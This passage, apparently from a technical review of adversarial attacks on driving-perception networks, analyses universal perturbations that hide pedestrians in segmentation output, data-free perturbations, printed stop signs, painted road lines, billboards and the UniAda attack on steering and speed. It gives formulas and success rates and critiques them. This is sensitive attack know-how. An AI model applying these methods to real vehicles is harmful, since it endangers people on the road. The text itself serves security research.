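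The team tried two goals on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from 44 cities. One was to make the network output the same street scene for every photograph. The other was to remove pedestrians from the output and leave the rest unchanged. For the second goal, they replaced each pedestrian pixel's label in $y_k$ with the label of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel. The table shows the results on 500 photographs not used to compute the patterns.

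| Budget $\epsilon$ | Pixels that match the fixed scene | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Other pixels unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

The figures for the fixed scene are hard to interpret at small budgets. Most street photographs have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so any two will match on many pixels, and the team did not report how many. The pedestrian figures count pixels rather than people, so a later stage of a driving system might still react to the remaining 8%. The pattern with a budget of 10 also changed 14% of the other pixels, and Metzen and colleagues thought that a person inspecting the output closely would probably become suspicious.

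Pedestrians fill only a small part of most scenes, so a loss that weighted every pixel equally hid just 41% of their pixels while preserving 96% of the rest. The team raised the hidden share to 92% by giving almost all the weight to pedestrian pixels, deliberately prioritizing hiding pedestrians over preserving the rest of the scene.

Without any adjustment, the pedestrian pattern also hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels in CamVid, another set of street images. The fixed-scene pattern transferred less well to a different network, PSPNet. It reduced the overlap between PSPNet's output and the correct labels from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the output's overlap with the attacker's chosen scene was only 9.5%. The sea lion pattern had likewise disrupted classifiers it was not made for without controlling their output.

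The fixed-scene pattern also supports the idea that universal perturbations contain features of their own. It had horizontal and vertical edges where the chosen scene had buildings and fences. When the team gave FCN-8s the pattern without any photograph, the output strongly resembled that scene.

Like other patterns that cover the whole frame, these require control over the digital image, as Metzen and colleagues acknowledged.

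### Patterns computed without training data

An attacker may have a network's parameters but not its training images. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) showed how to compute a universal pattern without any images. The method feeds the network only the pattern and adjusts the pattern to produce the strongest possible false activations in every layer, assuming that these will mask the features of a real image.

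In *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu developed a more general version that works on classification, segmentation and depth estimation because it does not depend on the form of the output. Zhang and colleagues compared the published fooling rates of such methods with their own.

| Method | Images used | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
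|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | Training photographs | 78.3% | 78.9% |
| Fast Feature Fool | None | 47.1% | 56.4% |
| Mopuri and colleagues | None | 63.1% | 71.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unrelated photographs | 92.2% | 76.8% |

A perturbation computed without any images is somewhat weaker than one computed from the training data, but using unrelated photographs restores most or all of the lost strength. Keeping the training data secret therefore offers little protection once an attacker knows the model's parameters.

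## First attacks on steering networks, 2017 to 2023

In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether printed patterns could fool a network in a moving car, where the viewing distance and angle constantly change.

### The dispute over distance and angle

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that movement would defeat adversarial patterns. They attacked YOLO, a network that finds and labels objects in a picture, using 100 cropped photographs of real stop signs. To favour the attacker, they let two of their three methods change each pixel value by up to 51, which is easy to see. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to viewing a full-sized sign from a few metres away.

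The most effective method at close range was a repeated version of the gradient-sign calculation. From 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 29% of these altered signs and 65% of the unaltered ones. From 1.5 metres, it detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the pattern had almost no effect. The team also calculated a destruction rate, the share of successful digital attacks that fail once someone prints and photographs the image. It rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres. The published percentages are consistent with counting only the signs whose unaltered print YOLO recognised, in which case the 86% represents about 24 of 28 signs.

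Lu and colleagues then fixed larger prints to an actual stop sign and drove towards it several times with YOLO running in the car. YOLO rarely mislabelled the altered signs. In one case it labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others. They concluded that a car taking a majority vote over recent frames would stop correctly.

Some of their own results suggested otherwise. The patterns they had computed for a separate traffic-sign classifier were coarser. With one kind of coarse pattern, YOLO detected 47% of the signs from 0.5 metres but only 7% from 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of the unaltered signs. This test used only 30 signs, but it suggests that each pattern works best at a particular distance. The team tested the effect of angle only briefly. More importantly, they had computed each pattern from a single photograph, so the calculation did not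 account for other views.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, changed the calculation. Their method, expectation over transformation, averages the attack over many simulated views:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^*\mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the original image or surface pattern, $x'$ is the altered one, and $y^*$ is the wrong label the attacker wants. Each $t$ is a random change of view, such as a rotation, a different distance or dimmer light, drawn from a chosen range $T$. The second term penalises visible changes, with weight $\lambda$. These changes are measured in LAB, a colour scale on which distances roughly match the differences people perceive. Each step draws new views, calculates the gradient through them and adjusts $x'$. Metzen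 and colleagues used a similar calculation for street scenes, but averaged over different photographs instead of views of one object.

The team altered 1,000 photographs and tested each under 1,000 new random changes of view. On average, an image classifier gave the attacker's label in 96.4% of views. For 200 altered surfaces on simulated three-dimensional objects, the average was 83.4%. The team also 3D-printed two objects and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and correctly in two. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59 and correctly in ten.

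Lu and colleagues had asked whether a pattern could work under most viewing conditions. These results showed that it could, but a wider range of views generally required a larger change to the object. The experiments also used a classifier whose parameters the attackers knew, not a detector in a moving car. Before the end of the year, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported patterns that fooled YOLO and a second detector across image sequences, and some that worked as physical objects. These required large perturbations.

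### Steering angles from the Udacity recordings

The first attacks on steering prediction were digital and image-specific. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) used 33,608 images from the Udacity competition, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. They knew all the parameters of the two networks they attacked. One, Epoch, came from a competition entry, and the other followed the layout of DAVE-2.

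The team first turned steering into a classification problem with three labels: left, straight and right. The two networks chose the correct label for 90% and 86% of images. For each of 300 images, the team then searched for the smallest change that would switch its label to each of the other two. For Epoch, a change with a Euclidean length of 0.82 was enough for every attempt to succeed, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image's 49,152 values, a change of that length shifts each value by about one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

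The network modelled on DAVE-2 required a length of 121.01, which the team attributed to its greater complexity. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that length would change every pixel value by more than half its full range, so the claim that minor changes can produce any chosen direction holds for only one of the two networks. Computing a perturbation took about 5 seconds per image for Epoch and 25 for the other network, far too slow for an attack on live video.

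For steering as a regression problem, they attacked only Epoch, minimising

$$\|\sigma\|_2 - c\,\big(F(x+\sigma)-y\big)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the perturbation, $F$ the network, $y$ the correct steering angle, and $c$ the weight given to causing an error. On 100 images, the attack multiplied the squared error by 2.43 in the median case, by more than 20 in a tenth of cases, and by 69 at most.

These ratios look worse than the errors behind them. The largest squared error under attack was 0.014, on a scale that divides steering angles by 25, so the prediction was wrong by about 3°. In the example the team shows, the predicted angle moved from −4.25° to −2.25°. A change of 2° would not have counted as a success even at the lowest threshold in *UniAda*, 3.5°. The network's mean squared error in ordinary testing was 0.03, which is higher than the worst error under attack, so the 100 images must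 have been ones that it originally predicted unusually well. (The published errors also disagree with one another, since the example has a squared error of 0.05, above the stated maximum.)

The experiment was entirely open-loop. It showed that an attacker could adapt a classification attack to steering, but it gave little reason to expect the attack to cause a crash.

### Black lines on a simulated road

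Boloor, He and colleagues ran closed-loop tests to measure what happened to the car. In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* and its extension later in 2019, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, they drew black lines on roads in CARLA and had the 2017 conditional imitation network drive over them. The lines were plainly visible but looked harmless, like skid marks.

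The researchers could not calculate gradients through the simulator, so they tried lines at different positions and angles and recorded how the car drove. Testing every combination becomes slow as the number of settings grows. A full sweep of two independently placed lines would take 12,960 runs, or about 45 days for one driving scenario. They therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which statistically estimates how well untested patterns would work and uses those estimates to choose the next one. The search tried 400 random patterns, then 600 guided ones. At 20 to 40 seconds per run, this takes about 6 to 11 hours on a single simulator.

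Right turns were the easiest to disrupt. In one frame of a right turn, the network's steering output was +0.58 without the painted lines and −0.18 with them, so the car steered left and crashed. During an ordinary left turn, the output was −0.24. The team traced the network's strongest responses back to the image and found that the lines had replaced the road's centre line as the main feature. This resembled the network's response to the kerb in a left turn, so the team suspected that the network treated the lines as a kerb.

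The search also depended on which quantity it maximised. The team compared the sum of the steering angles, the sum of the absolute differences from the angles in a normal drive, and the distance from the normal path. The table gives the share of the 600 guided runs in which the car entered the opposite lane or hit something.

| Quantity maximised | Right turn: opposite lane | Right turn: collision | Straight: opposite lane | Straight: collision | Left turn: opposite lane |
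|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 24.5% | 9.5% | 1% | 0% | 81.8% |
| Distance from normal path | 40.2% | 24.0% | 76.2% | 2.5% | 35.4% |
| Absolute steering difference | 100% | 95.2% | 77.3% | 7.5% | 99.8% |

No left turn ended in a collision. Each run tried a different pattern, and the search favoured patterns like those that had already worked. These percentages therefore measure how readily each search found harmful patterns, not the success rate of any single pattern.

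The sum of steering angles did poorly on straight roads because the network had learned to recover from disturbances. If the lines make the car steer 5° right for ten frames, and it then steers 5° left for ten frames to straighten up, the sum is zero, as in an undisturbed drive. But the car is now further to the right and may have left its lane. The absolute differences add up to 100°, so a search that uses them can detect the disturbance.

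In another experiment, the team tried to make the car take a wrong turn at a junction without hitting anything or leaving the road. They gave the network the command for the wrong turn and recorded its steering. They then restored the correct command and searched for lines that reproduced the recorded steering. This worked for five of the six changes of route, with success rates from 1.4% (right to left) to 25.9% (right to straight). No pattern made the car turn left when it should have gone straight.

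The attacker in these experiments does not need access to the network's parameters, but needs a copy of the network that can drive through the scene hundreds of times. Some patterns also disrupted a second CARLA network, trained by trial and error instead of imitation. The tests used the same simulated road, lighting and camera as the search, so they do not show how well the lines would work on real asphalt.

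### One billboard for every frame of an approach

A billboard offers the attacker a larger surface than a few lines do, and gradients can be used to design it. But it covers far more of the image up close than from a distance. Zhou, Li and colleagues, in *DeepBillboard*, computed one printed image for a whole approach by solving

$$\max_{\Delta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(x_i+p_i(\Delta)),\,A_i\big).$$

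$\Delta$ is the pattern, $x_i$ is frame $i$ of a recorded drive past the billboard, and $p_i$ shrinks and tilts the pattern to fit the billboard's place in that frame. $L$ measures the difference between the steering angle the network $f$ outputs and the correct angle $A_i$. If the pattern covered the whole image and $p_i$ left it unchanged, the formula would give a universal perturbation over one recording. The billboard pattern is therefore universal over the views of one approach, but the formula doesn't require it to work on another road.

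The best colour for a point on the billboard may differ from frame to frame. For each frame, the method therefore changes only the pixels that most affect steering in that frame, and it resolves overlaps by their effect on the total across all frames. It also avoids colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

Digitally inserted billboards caused average steering errors of up to 41.93° in tests on seven recorded scenes and four networks. The original DAVE-2 design had average errors above 10° in six of the seven scenes. A variant trained on images cropped to show only the road was the least affected overall, with averages from 0.44° to 25.01°. It may have learned to rely less on the roadside, but its dropout layers may also have helped. These layers switch off random units during training, which can make a network less sensitive to small changes.

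For the physical tests, the team put up a 6-by-4-foot billboard beside a straight campus road. They drove past it at 10 miles per hour to collect training videos, computed and printed a pattern, and drove past again at 20 miles per hour to record new videos. A person steered throughout. The table compares the average errors expected from the training videos with those in the new videos.

| Conditions and intended direction | Expected error | Measured error | Frames with error above 19.8° |
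|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, left | 23.34° | 8.88° | 32% |
| Sunny, right | 20.09° | 15.49° | 19% |
| Dusk, left | 42.27° | 26.44° | 100% |
| Dusk, right | 26.54° | 8.45° | 0% |
| Cloudy, left | 9.66° | 4.86° | 0% |
| Cloudy, right | 20.40° | 11.37° | 26% |

Every pattern moved the average in the intended direction on frames that the team had not used to compute the pattern, which is better evidence than a score on the training frames alone. But printing and a new drive reduced the errors to between about a third and three quarters of their size on the training videos.

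Zhou and colleagues chose 19.8° because they calculated that an error that large would move the car one metre sideways in a third of a second. The calculation overstates the sideways movement because it assumes that the car's direction of travel is immediately off by the full angle. They acknowledged that a true real-world test would require an autonomous vehicle, which they did not have.

### A sign that still looks normal

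The patterns from *DeepBillboard* were obvious to anyone looking at the billboard. Kong, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *PhysGAN*, wanted one that a driver would take for an ordinary advertisement. They trained a generator network to produce the altered sign and a discriminator network to tell it from the original. The generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GAN}} + \lambda\,\beta\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\ell\big(f(X),f(X')\big)\Big).$$

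The first term is small when the discriminator cannot tell the signs apart. In the second term, $X$ is a clip with the original sign, $X'$ is the same clip with the altered sign, and $\ell$ is the difference between the steering predictions for the two clips. This term shrinks as the predictions move apart, and the constant $\beta$ controls how quickly. The constant $\lambda$ balances the attack against the sign's appearance. The attacker needs the steering network's parameters.

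On seven recorded scenes of 20 frames each, the altered signs gave an adapted version of DAVE-2 a root-mean-square steering error of 8° to 12°, compared with 1° to 2° for the unaltered signs. A pattern confined to the sign but computed with the gradient-sign method for the middle frame alone produced an error of 2° to 4°. The two attacks differ in more than the number of frames used, but the comparison suggests that a pattern meant to work throughout a car's approach is more effective when it is computed over the whole approach.

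Kong and colleagues then printed the signs and recorded new drives past them. They describe the average steering error as reaching 19.17°, but their frame-by-frame results show that this was the largest error in a single frame, for an altered McDonald's advertisement. The average size of the error was about 4.8° for that sign and 7.2° for an altered Apple advertisement. The McDonald's sign had little effect until the car was close. The error averaged less than 1° over the first nine frames and about 12° over the last six.

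These tests were open-loop, so the team also approximated closed-loop driving. A person drove at 5 miles per hour and turned the wheel according to the calculated steering errors, holding each for one second. With the PhysGAN sign, the car reached the kerb in 10 seconds. With the unaltered sign, it stayed within 0.47 metres of the correct path and did not reach the kerb. The network never controlled the car, and the team did not say how many times they repeated the drive.

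### Optimising while the car drives

An attacker who uses a recording can add up the errors over fixed frames, but in a closed-loop test the pattern also changes the later frames. Let $s_t$ be the car's position, heading and speed at step $t$, and $I(s_t,\Delta)$ the camera image from there with the pattern in view. Then

$$s_{t+1} = h\big(s_t,\,f(I(s_t,\Delta))\big),$$

where $h$ describes how the car moves in response to a command. If the pattern works, the car soon leaves the path along which the attacker recorded the frames, and the pattern may have less effect when seen from the new position. Zhou and colleagues partly allowed for this by including training videos recorded to the left and right of the normal route.

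The timing of errors also matters more on the road than in a recording, where an error of 10° counts the same in the first frame and the last. If a moving car's heading changes by 2° starting 20 metres before the billboard, the car is 0.7 metres to one side when it reaches the billboard. An error in the last frame has almost no time to move the car before the billboard leaves the camera's view. Both billboard methods tended to produce their largest errors late in the approach, so their average errors may overstate how far a car would go off course.

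Boloor and colleagues avoided these problems by evaluating every pattern on a complete drive. This was practical only because they described each pattern with a few numbers, whereas a billboard has thousands of pixels to set. *DeepManeuver* (2023) targets the vehicle's trajectory instead of its steering output on separate frames. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) cites it among methods for testing autonomous vehicles.

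The networks in these experiments date from 2016 to 2018 and steered from a single image or a short clip, so the errors measured here don't apply to current planners. Researchers still use small steering networks, and *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) studies attacks on one that runs on physical vehicle platforms.

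## Universal perturbations against steering and speed, 2021 to 2024

The earlier attacks used lines and billboards that anyone on the road could see. In *Adversarial Driving*, Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2021) went back to faint changes over the whole image, but added them while the network was driving. They revised the paper several times and presented it at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium in 2023.

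They attacked DAVE-2, which takes a colour image of 160 by 320 pixels and outputs a single number from −1 (left) to 1 (right). They trained one copy for the Udacity simulator, one for the robot simulator Gazebo and one for a small real robot, using about 32,000 images in total. They report that all three copies were vulnerable, but their measurements come from the Udacity simulator.

### A loss without a correct answer

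The gradient-sign method needs a loss, which in training compares the network's output with the correct one. In recorded driving, the correct output is the human driver's steering, but when the network is driving, there is no record of what a person would have done from the car's current position. Wu and colleagues therefore used the network's own output on the clean image as the reference. They argued that a network too inaccurate for this would be dangerous even without an attack.

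Wu and colleagues put the model's current output $y$ directly into the gradient-sign formula, as $J_{\text{right}} = y$ for a right turn and $J_{\text{left}} = -y$ for a left turn. The training loss would not work with the clean output $\hat{y}$ in place of the correct answer. The squared error $(y-\hat{y})^2$ has the gradient $2(y-\hat{y})\nabla_x y$, which is zero on the clean image because $y=\hat{y}$ there, so the formula would leave the image unchanged.

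The image-specific version ran at 20 to 30 frames per second on a laptop processor and 600 to 700 on a graphics card, so saving computing time is a weak reason to use universal patterns, at least against a small network. The better reason is that they require less access, since an image-specific attack has to read every frame and calculate a gradient inside the vehicle.

### The universal algorithm

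The original universal algorithm requires boundaries between labels. Wu and colleagues used the sign of the output instead, so that "left" and "right" act as two labels with a boundary at zero. To compute a pattern $\eta$ that steers right, the algorithm goes through the frames of a recording as follows.

1. Add the current pattern to the next frame. If the network already steers right, go on to the next frame.
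2. If it does not, build a temporary push $\eta_t$ by stepping along the gradient of $J_{\text{right}}$ until the output changes sign. Each step has a Euclidean length of at most $\xi$.
3. Add a small share of the push to the pattern and project the result back into the budget:
$$\eta \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}_\epsilon\Big(\eta + \frac{\alpha}{\xi}\,\eta_t\Big).$$
4. After the last frame, start again, for $n$ passes in total.

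In the main experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.002, $\xi$ was 4 and $n$ was 500.

This algorithm counts a frame as finished once the steering output changes sign, even if the angle barely changes. A move from −0.01 to 0.01 is enough, and a frame on which the car already steers right contributes nothing.

The paper is inconsistent about the size limit. The main text sets a Euclidean length of at most 0.03, which it equates with 8/255. The algorithm's parameter list defines $\epsilon$ by the largest change to any pixel value, but the explanation beside it uses Euclidean length again. The results make sense only if $\epsilon$ is a limit per pixel value. A Euclidean length of 0.03, spread evenly over 153,600 values, would change each by only about a fiftieth of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. A limit of 8/255 per pixel value matches the strongest setting in the experiments, $\epsilon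 = 8$ on the 0 to 255 scale.

### Effects on the steering output

Wu and colleagues measured the average absolute change in steering over 800 attacks. For comparison, they added or subtracted $\epsilon$ at random for each pixel.

| Budget $\epsilon$ | Random noise | Universal | Image-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.037 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.111 | 0.478 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.129 | 0.733 |
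| 4 | 0.015 | 0.113 | 1.490 |
| 8 | 0.028 | 0.128 | 2.447 |

At $\epsilon = 1$, the image-specific attack had about 240 times the effect of random noise, which is broadly in line with the linear model's prediction for an image of this size. The universal pattern had about 55 times the effect of noise, or about a quarter of the image-specific attack's effect.

An earlier version of the paper by Wu and colleagues counts an attack as successful if it changes the steering by more than random noise does. This threshold is low, because noise at $\epsilon = 1$ changes the output by only 0.002. Deng and colleagues required a change of 0.3 on a scale of the same range. By that standard, Wu and colleagues' average image-specific attack succeeds, but their average universal attack fails. Yet the universal attacks that Deng and colleagues tested succeeded on nearly every image, so the weakness probably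 comes from Wu and colleagues' algorithm or its settings, not from universal patterns in general.

### Why a larger budget did not help

The universal pattern stopped improving at $\epsilon = 2$, while the image-specific attack kept getting stronger as $\epsilon$ increased. Wu and colleagues attribute this to limited generalisation. They say a stronger pattern increases the output for some images and decreases it for others, so the predictions vary more but the average deviation stays the same.

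The second half of that explanation does not fit the measure, which averages absolute changes, so a shift to the left does not cancel a shift to the right. If doubling a pattern's strength doubled every shift, including those in the wrong direction, the average would double too.

Another possible explanation is that the pattern itself stopped growing. Once a frame's output has the intended sign, the algorithm adds nothing more for that frame, however much of the budget is left. Each step in the inner loop also adds at most 0.002 to the pattern's Euclidean length. Changing all 153,600 values by 1 takes a length of about 392, which would require at least 196,000 steps even if they all pointed in the same direction. Changing them all by a full budget of 8 would require eight times as many. Updates from different frames may also cancel, which would be a form of the limited generalisation that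 Wu and colleagues suspected. They did not report how much of the budget each pattern used, which would have settled the question.

### What a few degrees do to a moving car

Wu and colleagues do not state what steering angle an output of 1 represents. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* reports that the steering angles in the Udacity competition recordings were divided by 25. Those recordings are separate from the simulator, but 25° is a reasonable illustrative value for an output of 1. At that scale, the universal pattern's average effect of 0.111 is about 2.8°.

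Suppose that a car with 2.7 metres between its front and rear axles travels at 10 metres per second on a straight road, and that the front wheels stay turned by $\delta$. After $t$ seconds it has moved sideways by about

$$y \approx \frac{v^2 t^2 \tan\delta}{2L},$$

where $v$ is the speed and $L$ the distance between the axles. For 2.8° and one second this gives 0.9 metres. A car 1.8 metres wide in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so its wheels would just reach the line.

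But this calculation assumes that the network never reacts. A driving network sees the lane markings shift as the car drifts and steers back. A simple model of this is

$$\delta = b - k\,y - h\,\psi,$$

where $b$ is the constant bias from the attack, $y$ the distance from the lane centre and $\psi$ the car's heading relative to the road. The constant $k$ is the number of degrees by which the network steers back for each metre of offset, and $h$ is its response to heading. When the car has settled, it is parallel to the road and its wheels are straight, so $\psi = 0$, $\delta = 0$ and

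$$y = \frac{b}{k}.$$

The response to heading does not affect where the car settles, but without it the car would keep swinging from side to side. Nobody measured $k$ for this network, so the table uses 5° per metre, again as an illustration, and treats the average effects at $\epsilon = 1$ as constant biases.

| Perturbation | Bias | Drift in one second, no correction | Final offset with correction |
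|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.05° | 0.02 m | 0.01 m |
| Universal | 2.8° | 0.9 m | 0.56 m |
| Image-specific | 12° | 3.7 m | 2.4 m |

With correction, the universal pattern leaves the car off-centre but inside its lane, while the image-specific attack pushes it out of the lane. This holds for any $k$ between about 3.3° and 14° per metre. With a weaker response of 2° per metre, the universal pattern alone would move the car 1.4 metres, taking it out of the lane.

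These assumptions favour the attacker in one respect. The published average ignores direction, so a pattern that sometimes pushes the wrong way would have a steady bias smaller than 2.8°.

### Why the harm appeared at sharp corners

The calculation agrees with what Wu and colleagues saw in the simulator. Under the image-specific attack, the car left the road within seconds. Under the universal one, it became difficult to control at sharp corners, because a pattern that pushes left makes right turns harder. (The paper's conclusion attributes both outcomes to the "image-agnostic" attack. The first must be a slip, since the results section attributes it to the image-specific one.)

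A bend adds to the offset if the network already steers too little in bends. Let $g$ be the number of degrees by which the clean network falls short of the angle the bend requires. If the attack pushes towards the outside of the bend, the car settles at

$$y = \frac{b+g}{k}.$$

A bend with a radius of 20 metres requires a wheel angle of about 7.7°. If the network supplies only 80% of that, $g$ is about 1.5°. With the same $k$ of 5° per metre, the clean car runs 0.3 metres wide, which is harmless. The universal pattern increases this to about 0.86 metres, enough to reach the edge of the lane. On a gentle bend with a radius of 200 metres, $g$ would be only 0.15° and the attacked car would be 0.59 metres off-centre, hardly more than on a straight road.

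Sharp corners also weaken the correction. The steering has a maximum angle, so a car that is already turning hard has less room to turn further. The network's response may be unreliable when the car is far from the lane centre, where the training data had fewer examples. A short corner can also end, or the car can leave it, before the offset has settled.

This explains an observation that is only qualitative. Wu and colleagues refer readers to a video of the corners and report no counts of crashes or lane departures for the universal pattern. *AD$^2$* later scored closed-loop attacks by the traffic infractions that followed, which measures harm more directly than a change in steering does.

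### UniAda's joint loss

In *UniAda* (2024), the source of the red-light experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted one pattern that would disturb both steering and speed. For a frame $x_n$ and control $i$ (steering or acceleration), their loss is

$$L_i(x_n,\tau) = \frac{1}{\beta}\exp\Big(-\frac{d_i}{\beta}\big(f_i(x_n+\tau)-f_i(x_n)\big)\Big),$$

where $f_i$ is the network's output for that control and $d_i$ is +1 or −1, depending on the intended direction. The constant $\beta$, which they set to 2, controls how quickly the loss falls. The loss starts at $1/\beta$. It shrinks as the output moves in the intended direction and grows if the output moves the other way. Zhang and colleagues then add up both losses over all $N$ frames of a clip and search for

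$$\arg\min_\tau \sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(a_S L_S(x_n,\tau)+a_A L_A(x_n,\tau)\Big) \quad \text{with every value of } \tau \text{ within } \pm\epsilon.$$

The weights $a_S$ and $a_A$ set the balance between steering and acceleration.

The search starts from an empty pattern and makes 250 passes through the clip. In each pass, it shuffles the frames and processes them in batches of five. For each batch, it averages the frames' gradients, uses the average to adjust the pattern slightly, and clips any value that exceeds the budget.

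Unlike the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, this algorithm keeps trying to shift a frame's output after it has the intended sign. With $\beta = 2$, a frame whose output has already moved by 40° in the intended direction still contributes roughly 70% as much to the next step as an unaffected frame, assuming both are equally sensitive to the pattern and outputs are in radians. Frames whose outputs have moved the wrong way contribute more than an unaffected frame.

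### Adaptive weights

With equal weights on steering and acceleration, the speed error in the black-car clip grew quickly at the start while the steering hardly changed. If the acceleration gradient is much larger than the steering gradient, it dominates their sum, and the search does little to change the steering.

Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust the weights during the search. For each control they calculate $N_i$, the average length of its weighted gradient over the current batch, and $l_i$, the current loss divided by its starting value. A high $l_i$ means that the attack on that control is lagging. Dividing $l_i$ by the average for the two controls gives $q_i$. The method then changes each weight to reduce

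$$f^{\text{weight}}_i = \big|\,N_i - \bar{N}\,q_i^{\gamma}\,\big|,$$

where $\bar{N}$ is the average of the two gradient lengths and $\gamma$ is 10. After each change it rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

If the acceleration loss has fallen to 80% of its starting value and the steering loss only to 95%, then $q$ is 0.91 for acceleration and 1.09 for steering. Raising these values to the tenth power widens the gap, giving about 0.4 and 2.3. The target length for the steering gradient is therefore 2.3 times the average, and the steering weight rises.

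In the black-car clip, the weights shifted towards steering and stabilised after about 600 steps. For CILRS, the final steering error was 18.6°, compared with 9.6° with equal weights, and the speed error was almost the same. Across the seven simulated clips, adaptive weights raised CILRS's average steering error from 22.2° to 29.2°. Three of the clips account for more than four fifths of this increase. In the red-light clip, adaptive weights made a difference of only 0.7°.

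The team repeated every experiment five times and found a statistically significant advantage for adaptive weights in 30 of 42 comparisons of mean error. The repeated runs used the same clips and trained networks, so these tests show that the search gives consistent results, but not that the advantage would hold on other roads.

### Errors on three networks

Zhang and colleagues tested CILRS and CILR in CARLA, and MotionTransformer, from Oinar and Kim's *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction* (2022), on real video. In every test the goal was to make the network steer right and speed up. Each cell gives the mean steering error in degrees, then the mean speed error in km/h.

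| Method | CILRS | CILR | MotionTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAda | 29.2 / 22.3 | 25.6 / 19.6 | 3.54 / 11.0 |
| UniAda with equal weights | 22.2 / 21.9 | 22.6 / 17.4 | 3.08 / 1.13 |
| DeepManeuver (universal) | 22.6 / – | 17.0 / – | 0.61 / – |
| DeepBillboard (universal) | 20.1 / – | 15.9 / – | 1.13 / – |
| Perturbation Attack (image-specific) | 16.6 / 18.9 | 13.3 / 15.0 | 2.69 / 1.53 |
| Gradient-sign method (image-specific) | 1.00 / 10.8 | 0.71 / 7.44 | 1.10 / −0.41 |

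DeepBillboard and DeepManeuver attack only steering. They were designed to create visible patterns on a surface in the scene, but Zhang and colleagues applied them to the whole image, with the same small limit on perturbation size as the other methods.

CILRS and CILR output an acceleration command, which the team converted to km/h. The thresholds in their success rates, 4.6, 13.8, 23.0 and 32.2 km/h, would correspond to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 if full acceleration counted as 46 km/h. On that reading, an error of 22.3 km/h means that the acceleration command rose by about half its range, not that a car went 22.3 km/h faster. According to Oinar and Kim, MotionTransformer predicts speed instead of acceleration, so its 11.0 km/h is not directly comparable with the other two figures.

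The effect also varied widely around the average. The pattern raised CILRS's speed output by more than 32.2 km/h on 49% of frames, but did not raise it by even 4.6 km/h on a quarter of frames.

### How a universal pattern beat image-specific ones

Wu and colleagues found that image-specific attacks were about four times as strong as universal ones at $\epsilon = 1$. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for both image-specific methods they tried. With equal budgets and a perfect search, a universal pattern cannot win. If $s_n(\tau)$ is the change in output on frame $n$, then

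$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_{\|\tau_n\|\le\epsilon} s_n(\tau_n) \;\ge\; \max_{\|\tau\|\le\epsilon}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}s_n(\tau),$$

because an image-specific attacker is always free to use the universal pattern on every frame. UniAda's lead on steering therefore shows that the image-specific searches stopped far short of the best available perturbation, or were not aiming solely at steering. Both were true here.

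The gradient-sign method takes a single step, while UniAda makes 250 passes through the clip. Zhang and colleagues applied the gradient-sign method to the equally weighted sum of the steering and acceleration losses, so the sign for each pixel value follows whichever gradient is larger. The results suggest that the acceleration gradient was usually larger, because on CILRS the method caused about half of UniAda's speed error but only a thirtieth of its steering error. When Wu and colleagues applied the same one-step calculation to steering alone, it changed DAVE-2's output by nearly half of its one-sided range.

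Different networks may also respond differently to such attacks. Deng and colleagues found that a gradient-sign attack was by far the weakest of their five methods, with a success rate of at most 59.2% on any network. In one example on the Epoch network, it distorted the image heavily but changed the steering by only 0.07, while the other attacks changed it by close to 0.3 or more.

Perturbation Attack is a stronger baseline because it takes repeated steps. But Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021), a different group from the *UniAda* team, designed it for networks that locate objects in three dimensions, in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*. The *UniAda* team replaced the attack's loss with their own equally weighted one and kept the best settings from the original publication. Settings that suit an object detector may not suit a steering network,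 and equal weights had also weakened UniAda.

The comparison between attacks on one control and on two controls raises the same issue. A version of UniAda that attacked only CILRS's steering reached 23.7°, less than the 29.2° that the joint version achieved while also attacking acceleration. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two goals share useful information. This may be true of the search, which could avoid getting stuck when it has two goals. But the joint pattern was also available to the steering-only version, which simply did not find it. (In the same comparison, the joint version's speed error is 23.0 km/h instead of 22.3.)

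### How much 14 short clips can show

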